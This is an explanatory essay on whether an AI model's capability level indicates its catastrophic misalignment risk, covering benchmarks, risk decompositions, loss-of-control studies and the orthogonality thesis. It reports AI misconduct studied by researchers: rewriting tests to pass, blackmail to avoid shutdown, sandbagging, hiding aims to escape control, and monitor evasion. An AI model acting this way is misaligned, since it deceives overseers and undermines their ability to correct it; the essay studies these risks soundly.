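# Whether an AI system's capability level shows how great its catastrophic misalignment risk is

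## What capability, misalignment and catastrophic risk mean

An AI system's capability level is how well it performs across tasks when it is trying to do well. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and catastrophic misalignment risk is the probability that such a system causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Researchers measure capability level whenever a company releases a new model. Nobody can measure the risk directly, because it concerns an event that has not happened, and people disagree about whether capability level can be used as a sign of it.

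Late in 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims record scores for it on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at a computer terminal. It scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on the first, and the gain on the second was 9 percentage points. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety testing. OpenAI found the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The model is therefore clearly better at hard tasks and behaves about as well as before. The dispute is about whether results like these should make someone think a misalignment catastrophe is more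 likely, and why.

One view is that an AI system's capability level does not show how great its catastrophic misalignment risk is. This view draws on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that a system could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. If that is right, a higher score on a science test is no evidence of what the system's goals are, and a misalignment catastrophe depends on those goals.

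The opposite view is that greater capability clearly makes catastrophe more likely. A system with the wrong aims can do little damage while it is inept, but a great deal once it can plan over weeks, break into computers and persuade people. Developers cannot yet verify the aims of the systems they train, so on this view each gain in ability adds to the danger, whatever the aims turn out to be.

### How researchers measure capability level

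The simplest measure of capability is a single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. FrontierSWE v2, for instance, tests programming work that a model carries out over many steps on its own. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 69.9% on it, against 56.3% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Both the ranking of models and the gain from one version to the next depend on the benchmark. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 53.9% and Fable 5.2 second with 51.4%. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable's score rose from 27.6% to 64.9% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, a much larger gain than in programming.

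A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its task and manages its working memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which a system has to work out the rules itself. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a specialised harness that rival developers could not use, and 62.7% with a neutral one.

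Composite indices combine many benchmarks and are meant to reduce the effect of any one test's quirks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which is built on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the scores at once. The fit gives each AI model a number for its general ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve upward as ability rises. Because many AI models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on a common scale even where the older tests have become too easy to separate the newer models. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI explains that it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only differences between models are meaningful.

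Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Epoch AI's index in early September 2026, with a score of 162.5, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra later that month gave that model 167. The highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the central estimates for several competing models, so the index is much better for showing trends over years than for ranking the current top models. It also has the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, and a specialized model may score low even if it is excellent in its own field.

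A third measure, the time horizon, has a more natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks cannot separate the stronger models that have come since. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, but nobody can check this while METR's tasks are at their limit.

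### What counts as misalignment, and which kinds could be catastrophic

Misalignment means that a system pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the mundane example of a model that advises someone to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic. By that standard, every system in use is sometimes misaligned, and the interesting differences are between cases of misalignment.

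Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program and tells it that the job is finished when the automated tests pass. The model can't find the fault, so it rewrites the tests so that any program passes them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the way success is measured instead of doing the intended task. The model does this because its training rewarded passing tests, and any aim it has ends with the task. The developer is left with a broken program and will probably notice when somebody runs it.

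A hypothetical second system acquires a lasting aim of its own during training. It behaves well in every test so that its developers won't discover the aim and retrain it. It does good work on the company's security software, but leaves in a weakness that it can use later to escape the company's control and gather resources. This is egregious misalignment, meaning misalignment strong enough that a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them. This system differs from the cheating programmer partly in scale, but mostly in that it has already planned for people's attempts to correct it, which the cheating programmer does nothing to stop.

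CSIS places the worst behaviour seen so far between these two. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model working inside a simulated company read fictional emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him. CSIS treats the blackmail as a real harmful act that served some other objective, and holds that researchers have not yet shown that models can form stable objectives that make undermining human control an enduring goal.

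Only some misalignment could end in catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the steps that such a disaster would normally need: a hazardous process starts, it has real effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation-scale damage follows, and efforts to preserve or rebuild what matters also fail. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the others, so each needs its own argument. The rewritten tests reach the second step and usually stop there, because someone notices and fixes the program. A system that hides its aims and seeks power is dangerous because it undermines people's attempts to intervene.

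Small faults can still be harmful in some settings. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions all depend on the same models, their failures may coincide. A habit of faking test results is a nuisance in one programmer's project but could be dangerous in software that checks the safety of a power grid. Much therefore depends on affordances, which are the tools, permissions, autonomy and scale of use that people give a system. Affordances are separate from capability level, so a company that gives its existing model administrator passwords changes what the model can do without changing its benchmark scores. This is one reason Sienicki and Sienicki reject the view that greater capability simply means greater danger. For harm by an autonomous system, they consider a combination of conditions, including capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and the ability to persist.

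Writers also differ on how severe an outcome they have in mind. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, count a risk as extreme if the harm reaches tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sienicki and Sienicki consider three much worse outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way of regaining it. Disempowerment might happen gradually, through delegation, without any single disaster. "Catastrophic" here covers mass death short of extinction as well as lasting loss of control. A harm that barely meets the threshold in Shevlane and colleagues would be terrible, but much less severe than most of this range.

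### Ability and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, proposed dividing the problem between two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure how far a model is able to cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations measure how far it has the propensity to do so. Propensity here means how readily a system behaves in a given way when it is able to and nobody has asked it to.

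The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation (a model's breaking out of its environment and running copies of itself elsewhere). Deception is also on the list, and a model has this capability if it can construct a believable falsehood, predict how a person will react to it, and keep track of what it must withhold. A model might have all of these skills and never lie to anyone. To find out whether it does lie, seek power or resist being shut down, a tester has to run a different kind of test that gives the model an opportunity to do so and observes its behaviour.

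An ordinary benchmark records how well a model does what someone asks, not whether it would misbehave given the opportunity. Two models could each solve 70% of the same programming problems even if one of them would copy itself to an outside server given the chance, because none of the problems offers that chance. Adding harder problems would not reveal the difference, because they also test only performance on the assigned task. Propensities may still rise or fall with scores from one model to the next, but finding out requires measuring both.

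Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For capability they use a standard formula from the theory of exams:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The chance of success always rises with ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and when a = 1, a system with ability two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time.

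Propensities behave differently, since a system can have too much of one as well as too little. Consider a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the last. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

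P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the question, and A scales the peak to 1. The resulting curve is hill-shaped. If u goes to infinity, so that the propensity can never be too strong, the second curve drops out and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

They tried this on six families of language models, shifting each model's propensities in either direction and using easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either alone. This is decent evidence that the two are different quantities and that a capability score leaves out something that matters. But the four propensities tested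 were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and readiness to speak about things one does not know. None of these closely resembles a readiness to deceive developers, and answering a multiple-choice question is very different from having an opportunity to act unsupervised.

A model's propensities can also distort measurements of its capability. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score than its skill deserves. A model can also score too low on purpose. CSIS describes research by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo in which a model taking a chemistry test saw a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well, and reasoned that it should get some answers wrong. This is why the definition of capability level includes the words "when it is trying". Capability can distort tests of propensity too. Shevlane and colleagues list situational awareness among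 the dangerous capabilities, and this includes a model's ability to tell testing from real use and act differently in each. In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports more signs of such evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so similar alignment results for the two models are less reassuring than they look.

### Misalignment and misuse

Much of the evidence that capable AI is dangerous concerns misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm and the system helps. The system may be working exactly as designed. In misalignment, the system itself departs from what its developers and users intended, which can happen without anyone wanting to cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues treat both as sources of extreme risk, but leave aside accidents caused purely by incompetence and harms that arise mainly from how AI interacts with wider social and economic forces.

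According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to any user and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos. These safeguards change what a malicious customer could get out of the model, but they are not evidence about what aims the model itself might have.

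The tests behind such safeguards also need careful interpretation, because they can measure what people are able to do with an AI's help. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an exercise in which teams worked on a task with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 judged that they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one of the capability thresholds at which a developer requires extra safeguards, and much of the concern there is about human attackers.

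Some of this evidence also applies to misalignment risk. The ability to find and exploit holes in software would help a criminal, and would equally help a misaligned system trying to escape its developers, so a cyber result is evidence about the ability half of misalignment risk but not the propensity half. The most worrying skills also differ between misuse and misalignment. A terrorist can supply the intention, the planning and the physical work, and may need only a piece of expert knowledge from the model. A misaligned system acting against its developers would have to make the plan itself, sustain it over time and stay undetected, so long-horizon planning and situational awareness matter more, and skill at explaining laboratory methods to beginners matters less.

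Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Shevlane and colleagues say that an alignment evaluation should check, among other things, whether a model resists malicious users who try to access its dangerous capabilities. A model that gives in to them is misaligned in the wide sense, because it has departed from its developers' intentions, even though it is the user who intends the harm.

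## What a usable proxy for risk would have to do

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of one that is too hard to measure directly. Whether capability level is a good enough proxy for catastrophic misalignment risk depends on what it is used for. A regulator with three inspectors and thirty systems to inspect wants to rank the systems by risk. An insurer wants to estimate how large the risk is. A company about to publish a small model wants to rule the risk out, and a laboratory planning its security for the next two years wants to know when to introduce precautions. Each use needs a different statistical relation between capability and risk, so a measure that works for one can fail for another.

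### The relation that each use requires

A proxy used for ranking only has to put systems in the right order. Of any two systems, the one with the higher score should usually be the riskier, but the scores don't have to show how much riskier it is. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.5 means that three pairs in four are right. That would help the inspectors, but only if it held among the systems they are choosing between. Capability might order all models since 2020 quite well and still be useless for ranking the five strongest models released in one autumn.

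Estimating the size of the risk requires a rule that turns each score into a probability and is right on average. Of all the systems to which the rule assigns a risk of 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 1,000 should go on to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can yet check this against experience. A perfect ranking of systems by risk would not be enough, because ten systems could be in the same order whether their risks ranged from one in a billion to one in a million or from 5% to 50%.

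To rule out risk on the basis of a capability score, a company needs a threshold below which the risk is tolerably small for every system, including one with the worst possible goals. How widely the risk varies above that threshold does not matter. Even a close correlation between capability and risk would not be enough, because a single system below the threshold that could cause a catastrophe would invalidate it.

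A measure used to time precautions has to rise before the risk does, and early enough for people to act. If better security takes a year to build, a warning six months ahead comes too late. Some false alarms are tolerable, because acting a year early costs money and delays useful products, but acting a year late may be useless.

### Three probabilities multiplied together

How far capability can serve any of these uses becomes clearer if we split the risk into three parts:

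risk = P(misaligned) × P(able to cause catastrophe, given misaligned) × P(has the opportunity, given both)

A system is "misaligned" here if it would attempt something catastrophic if it saw a way to do so. It is "able" if it has the skill to succeed when nobody tries to stop it. It has the opportunity if the tools and access people give it, and the gaps in their monitoring, allow it to act. Capability level bears most directly on the probability that the system is able.

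The second and third probabilities have to be conditional because the three conditions may occur together more or less often than they would by chance. Suppose that out of 100 models, 10 are misaligned and 10 could cause a catastrophe. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 would give an estimate of one model that is both, but the actual number could be anywhere from zero, if the groups don't overlap, to ten, if they are the same models. An accurate estimate therefore requires knowing how many of the misaligned models could cause a catastrophe.

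Opportunity probably depends strongly on both capability and alignment. Companies give more permissions to models that are good at their work, and they restrict models they catch misbehaving. But a misaligned model capable enough to hide its aims would avoid those restrictions and be trusted as if it were aligned. The average opportunity across all models could therefore be far higher or lower than the opportunity that capable, misaligned models have.

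The table applies the formula to four imaginary models. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Model | P(misaligned) | P(able, given misaligned) | P(opportunity, given both) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0032 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| D | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.00064 |

Model B is 6.4 times riskier than Model A, although it is only a fifth as likely to be misaligned. Its ability is 20 times greater and its opportunity 1.6 times greater, so it would have to be 1/32 as likely as A to be misaligned for the two to be equally risky. Claude Mythos Preview is a real example of this pattern, since Anthropic judged it both better aligned and more dangerous than its earlier models.

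Ranking by capability puts A and B in the right order, but it can't separate B from C, which is as able as B but five times riskier because it is five times as likely to be misaligned. It also ranks D as riskier than B, because D is twice as able, when D is only a fifth as risky. Which of these comparisons is typical depends on how much each probability varies among the systems in question. Ability may differ by a factor of thousands between a small model from 2020 and a leading model from 2026, which would outweigh most differences in misalignment and opportunity. Leading models released at about the same time differ little in ability, so misalignment and opportunity determine their order.

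The formula is less useful for estimating the size of the risk than it looks, because errors multiply too. Suppose someone arrives at Model B's numbers, but the estimates for misalignment and ability could each be off by a factor of five in either direction. The risk could then be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.08. Better capability tests would narrow only the uncertainty about ability.

### Low capability can rule risk out, but high capability cannot establish it

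No probability exceeds 1, so the product can never be larger than its smallest term. If a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, its risk is at most 1 in 100,000, even if it is certainly misaligned and nobody is watching it. High ability, however, does not guarantee high risk. If a system is certainly able to cause a catastrophe, its risk is the chance that it is misaligned and has the opportunity, which could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1.

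The same reasoning would work for a system that was certainly aligned, or one that could not affect anything outside a sealed room. Ability differs from these conditions only in that developers have tests for it. Anthropic, for instance, argues in one of its risk reports that its models have limited ability to complete long software tasks and to reason in ways people cannot read. Several companies build such arguments from inability into their safety policies.

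An argument of this kind can fail even if its arithmetic is correct. The model may be sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it can, and Anthropic separately considers whether this could distort its assessment. The test may miss the one skill in which the model is unusually strong, or a better harness may later improve the model's performance. The skill needed to cause a catastrophe also depends on the model's affordances, since a model that already controls a critical system needs much less skill to do great harm than one that would have to break in first. A company that wants to use a capability ceiling therefore has to leave a generous margin below it.

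In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

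In early 2026, METR could not rule out misaligned motives, and the reassuring part of its conclusion rested on what the agents were unable to do. That reassurance holds only while the agents remain unable to do those things. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months because capabilities were advancing so quickly. Capability can be used this way to time precautions without predicting whether the next model's goals will be better or worse. However, the assessment depended on the companies' cooperation, and any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information.

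Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 uses a more elaborate product of factors. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company separates the misalignment it has already seen from severe kinds it has not seen, and divides the unseen kinds into those that would show up everywhere and those that would show up only in particular contexts. For each kind, it considers roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm would follow and whether safeguards would fail to prevent it. The probability of the known kinds is high, since Anthropic has examples of them, but the company considers their total risk low because it thinks they would do little harm and that safeguards would probably catch them.

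Much of the case rests on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If models cannot hide bad behaviour, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it. A more capable model is more likely to be able to cause a catastrophe, and its clean record is also weaker evidence that it is aligned. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds many of the arguments hand-wavy. Because the evidence weakens as capability grows, there is good reason to distrust a low estimate of misalignment that a developer carries over unchanged from weaker models to stronger ones.

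*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned behaviour in AI agents, divides the problem differently. It adapts the "fraud triangle" from the study of financial crime into perceived threat, perceived opportunity and reasoning. The first two depend on what the system believes about its situation, which the three probabilities leave out. A misaligned system may pass up a real opportunity because it wrongly believes somebody is watching, or may act in front of a monitor it has not noticed.

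### A score for motive, capability and evasion

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, put numbers on a similar division. They scored 13 language models on three factors:

- Misaligned motive (M) covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias in favour of AI over humans, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety.
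- Harm-enabling capability (C) covers autonomy, cyber skills, and abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Monitoring evasion (E) covers situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion and sabotage of the monitor.

That makes 13 aspects, which they measured with 29 tasks. Each task gives a score from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues averaged the tasks within each aspect, then the aspects within each factor, and multiplied the three averages to get a loss-of-control score:

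LoC = M × C × E

The score was tested against the models' behavior in 400 simulated cases in closed environments. A case counted as a failure only if the model carried out the harmful act and a monitor, another language model, did not catch it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. For single combinations of model and scenario it was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

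These results are encouraging for a ranking, but they come from only 13 models. A standard 95% interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and the models are not 13 independent cases, because five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. In some scenarios the instructions push the model towards the harmful act, so a failure there may reflect obedience as much as any aim of the model's own.

The models' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. Larger and better-reasoning models tended to score higher, but among the most capable models the order no longer followed capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. The two resemble Models B and C in the table above, which are equally capable but differ greatly in risk. Situational awareness was high in almost every model, averaging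 0.71. Most models could tell they were being monitored, but far fewer did much about it, with sandbagging averaging only 0.18 and sabotage 0.21.

Average benchmark scores cannot be multiplied as if they were probabilities. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in its reasoning mode had a motive score of 0.39, but this does not mean it has a 39% chance of being misaligned in the sense that matters for a catastrophe. One of the tasks behind the motive score counts how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, which most users would welcome. An average also does not show which motive is present. A model that seeks power at every chance but has no other bad motive would score 0.2, and so would a model with a slight tendency toward all five motives. A loss-of-control score of 0.17 is therefore not a 17% chance of losing control, and the scores cannot be used to estimate the size of the risk.

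Even the ranking depends on the choice of tests. Suppose two hypothetical models have the same evasion score, but Model X scores 0.3 on motive and 0.4 on capability, while Model Y scores 0.2 and 0.7. Multiplying motive by capability gives 0.12 for X and 0.14 for Y, so Y looks riskier. If the testers switch to easier capability tasks and both capability scores rise by 0.3, the products become 0.21 for X and 0.20 for Y. X now looks riskier, although neither model has changed. This could not happen with real probabilities, because the probability of an event in the world does not depend on how hard the testers made the questions.

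Multiplying also treats the factors as if each could be measured separately, but the study's results suggest that they are connected. Turning on the reasoning mode of the Qwen models raised their motive scores by 18% to 33% and generally raised their capability scores too. Some of the evasion tasks measure skill under instruction, such as persuading a second model of a falsehood when assigned that side of a debate, but the decomposition needs the probability that a model will evade monitoring when it has a misaligned aim of its own. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their product captures the need for all three factors together but leaves open finer interactions between them.

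### Whether such properties can be combined at all

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, looked at the same kind of evidence and decided not to combine it. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that threat models link to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would apply in real use.

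Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible" and autonomous replication "speculative", the latter because the two studies of it conflicted. No study got a good rating for how well its results carry over to real use. These labels grade the evidence and are not probabilities, so "weakly plausible" does not mean unlikely. Uuk and colleagues declined to combine the eight ratings into one figure for loss of control. The threat models treat the properties as necessary contributors, but nobody knows whether having all of them would be sufficient, and there is no validated model of how they combine.

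Uuk and colleagues also warn that the properties may interact, so rating each one in isolation may understate or overstate the risk. For example, situational awareness could be a prerequisite for sandbagging. Suppose a model recognises 70% of its tests, underperforms on a quarter of those, and never underperforms on the rest. It then both recognises and underperforms on 17.5% of all tests. Someone who multiplied the 70% recognition rate by the 17.5% underperformance rate would get about 12%, which is too low because it counts awareness twice. In other cases, the error could be an overestimate.

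A formula for risk that included "situational awareness" would give very different answers depending on how the term was defined. Huang and colleagues treat situational awareness as well established in leading models, while Uuk and colleagues found the balance of evidence slightly against it. They differ partly because Uuk and colleagues' review covers models up to mid-2025 and the newer study includes later ones, and partly because they mean different things by the term. Uuk and colleagues wanted evidence that a model has real knowledge of itself and is not repeating something it memorised. In the newer tests, a model has to match a text to a stage of a model's development or find the monitoring program among some files. It could do well on these tests without meeting Uuk and colleagues' standard.

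The reviewers' caution seems right for estimating the size of the risk, but too strict for ranking models by risk. A rough score that ranks most pairs of models correctly is useful even if nobody can justify its exact form. But it must be shown to work on failures that its designers did not build, and Huang and colleagues designed both the score and the scenarios.

### Different behaviour at the same ability

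A proxy based on capability alone can't distinguish between models of equal ability that behave differently. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B extra training against the bad motives on which it had scored highest. Its failure rate in the simulated cases fell from 0.32 to 0.25, while its average on five ordinary benchmarks fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion this model was best at, the failure rate fell to 0.22. Together, the two changes cut the risk in these simulations by almost a third, and hardly any of that reduction would show up in a capability score.

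The hill-shaped formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues is a more general way to measure such differences. A language model first labels each question with the range of propensity within which a system would answer it correctly. If the choice is between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong answer, so the range is narrow. If the blue pot holds $200, a system can have a much stronger preference for red and still answer correctly. The researchers then estimate a system's propensity by finding the value that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

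The models differed a good deal on the four propensities tested, from colour preference to risk aversion, before anyone tried to steer them. On a scale where the instructions ran from −3 to +3, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which is extreme risk-seeking, and a small DeepSeek model scored +1.10. Instructions could also move most models reliably along the scale. A model could therefore be cautious for one customer and reckless for another with no change in its underlying ability, so any probability of misalignment has to refer to a model as people actually use it.

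Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested how much information about a model's propensities adds to information about its capabilities. They trained programs to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, with and without the information about propensities. They measured accuracy by how often a program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing gives 0.5. On benchmarks that the programs had not seen in training, including propensities raised this figure by 0.019 on average, with improvements for 10 of 12 models. On new questions from benchmarks they had seen, there was no significant gain.

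Propensities may be more than the minor correction to capability that this result suggests, because the benchmarks consisted of ordinary questions, where ability decides most of the outcome and a system's willingness to do harm plays no part. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when systems work on long tasks, use tools and deal with people, but they have not tested this yet.

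## What the orthogonality thesis says about ability and goals

The tests of risk aversion showed that models of similar ability can have quite different propensities. The orthogonality thesis is a far more general claim about all possible minds. It is probably true, but it does not imply that a benchmark score provides no evidence about a system's goals, although people often cite it for that conclusion.

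### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom (2012) put forward the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* as a warning against imagining AI systems as people. Human minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds, even though human personalities seem to differ enormously. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because evolution would have shaped it too. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) could be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible.

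Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A person could use this skill to get food into a besieged city or to keep food out. Benchmarks measure something close to this, since they test how well a system achieves a goal that somebody else has chosen.

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point represents a possible agent. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, or the processing power to connect them to its decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

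A footnote in the paper limits the thesis further. Bostrom claims that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system (one far more intelligent than any human) some chosen goal, including a goal that respects human beings. Elsewhere in the paper, he says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. That is a separate claim about engineering, which someone could reject while accepting the thesis.

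Bostrom finds some support for the thesis in the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone to act. If Hume was right, a system intelligent enough to realise that cruelty is wrong would not stop being cruel as a result unless it already wanted to avoid doing wrong.

The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate action on their own. A system might have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Bostrom also suggests that engineers might build a system that has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires but still pursues whatever goal they give it.

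Bostrom separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom does not need to disagree, because the man could still be excellent at planning. The orthogonality thesis is therefore easier to defend than it first appears, since a system can count as superintelligent even if its goals make no sense.

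### Armstrong's narrower version

Stuart Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He notes that an agent that wants to be much less efficient could hardly have become intelligent, and that another agent's goal might be so complicated that describing it would take five planets' worth of material. He therefore defends a restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

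For systems that people might actually build, Armstrong makes the slightly weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what an agent's goals could be. One of his arguments starts from an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Engineers could connect it to a system of ordinary human ability that has some goal G. This system would query the oracle about each available action and choose the one that best served G. The combination would be a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is possible only with certain goals must therefore explain why nobody could build the oracle.

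The argument is strong if the oracle answers accurately, which its builders might find hard to ensure. But Armstrong recognises that it concerns what people could build if they tried, rather than what they are likely to build. He expects a specific team to build the first advanced AIs using specific methods, probably aiming at a narrow part of the space of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that they cannot rely on intelligence to produce good goals and will have to work on the goals directly.

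### From possible goals to benchmark scores

The argument that human-level benchmark results reveal nothing about goals, and so nothing about the risk of catastrophe, can be set out in six steps:

1. More or less any level of ability can be combined with more or less any final goal.
2. Benchmarks measure ability.
3. So a human-level score is compatible with more or less any final goal.
4. So a human-level score does not change the probability that a system has any particular goal.
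5. Whether a misaligned system causes a catastrophe depends on its goals.
6. So a human-level score is no evidence about catastrophic misalignment risk.

Step 1 is the thesis, and step 2 is close enough to true for this purpose, although cheating and deliberate underperformance can distort a score. Step 3 follows from them. Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because a score can be compatible with every goal and still be evidence for some goals over others. Step 6 would not follow even if step 4 were true, because the risk depends on ability as well as goals.

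Step 4 is wrong because aligned and misaligned systems could both exist at every level of ability while one kind was much more common among the highest scorers. Similarly, some smokers never get lung cancer and some people who have never smoked do, but smoking is still strong evidence about a person's chance of getting the disease.

The word "orthogonal" makes this mistake easier to make. In geometry it means "at right angles", which describes the axes of Bostrom's graph, but statisticians sometimes use it for quantities that are uncorrelated. A graph of people's height against weight also has its axes at right angles, but its points slope upwards because taller people tend to be heavier.

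People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

- **Possibility:** a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so nobody can simply assume that it will be friendly. This is what Bostrom and Armstrong argue for.
- **A substantial chance of unfriendly goals:** advanced AI may well turn out to have goals that conflict with ours. This is plausible, but it needs evidence about how developers build AI systems and how well their methods work.
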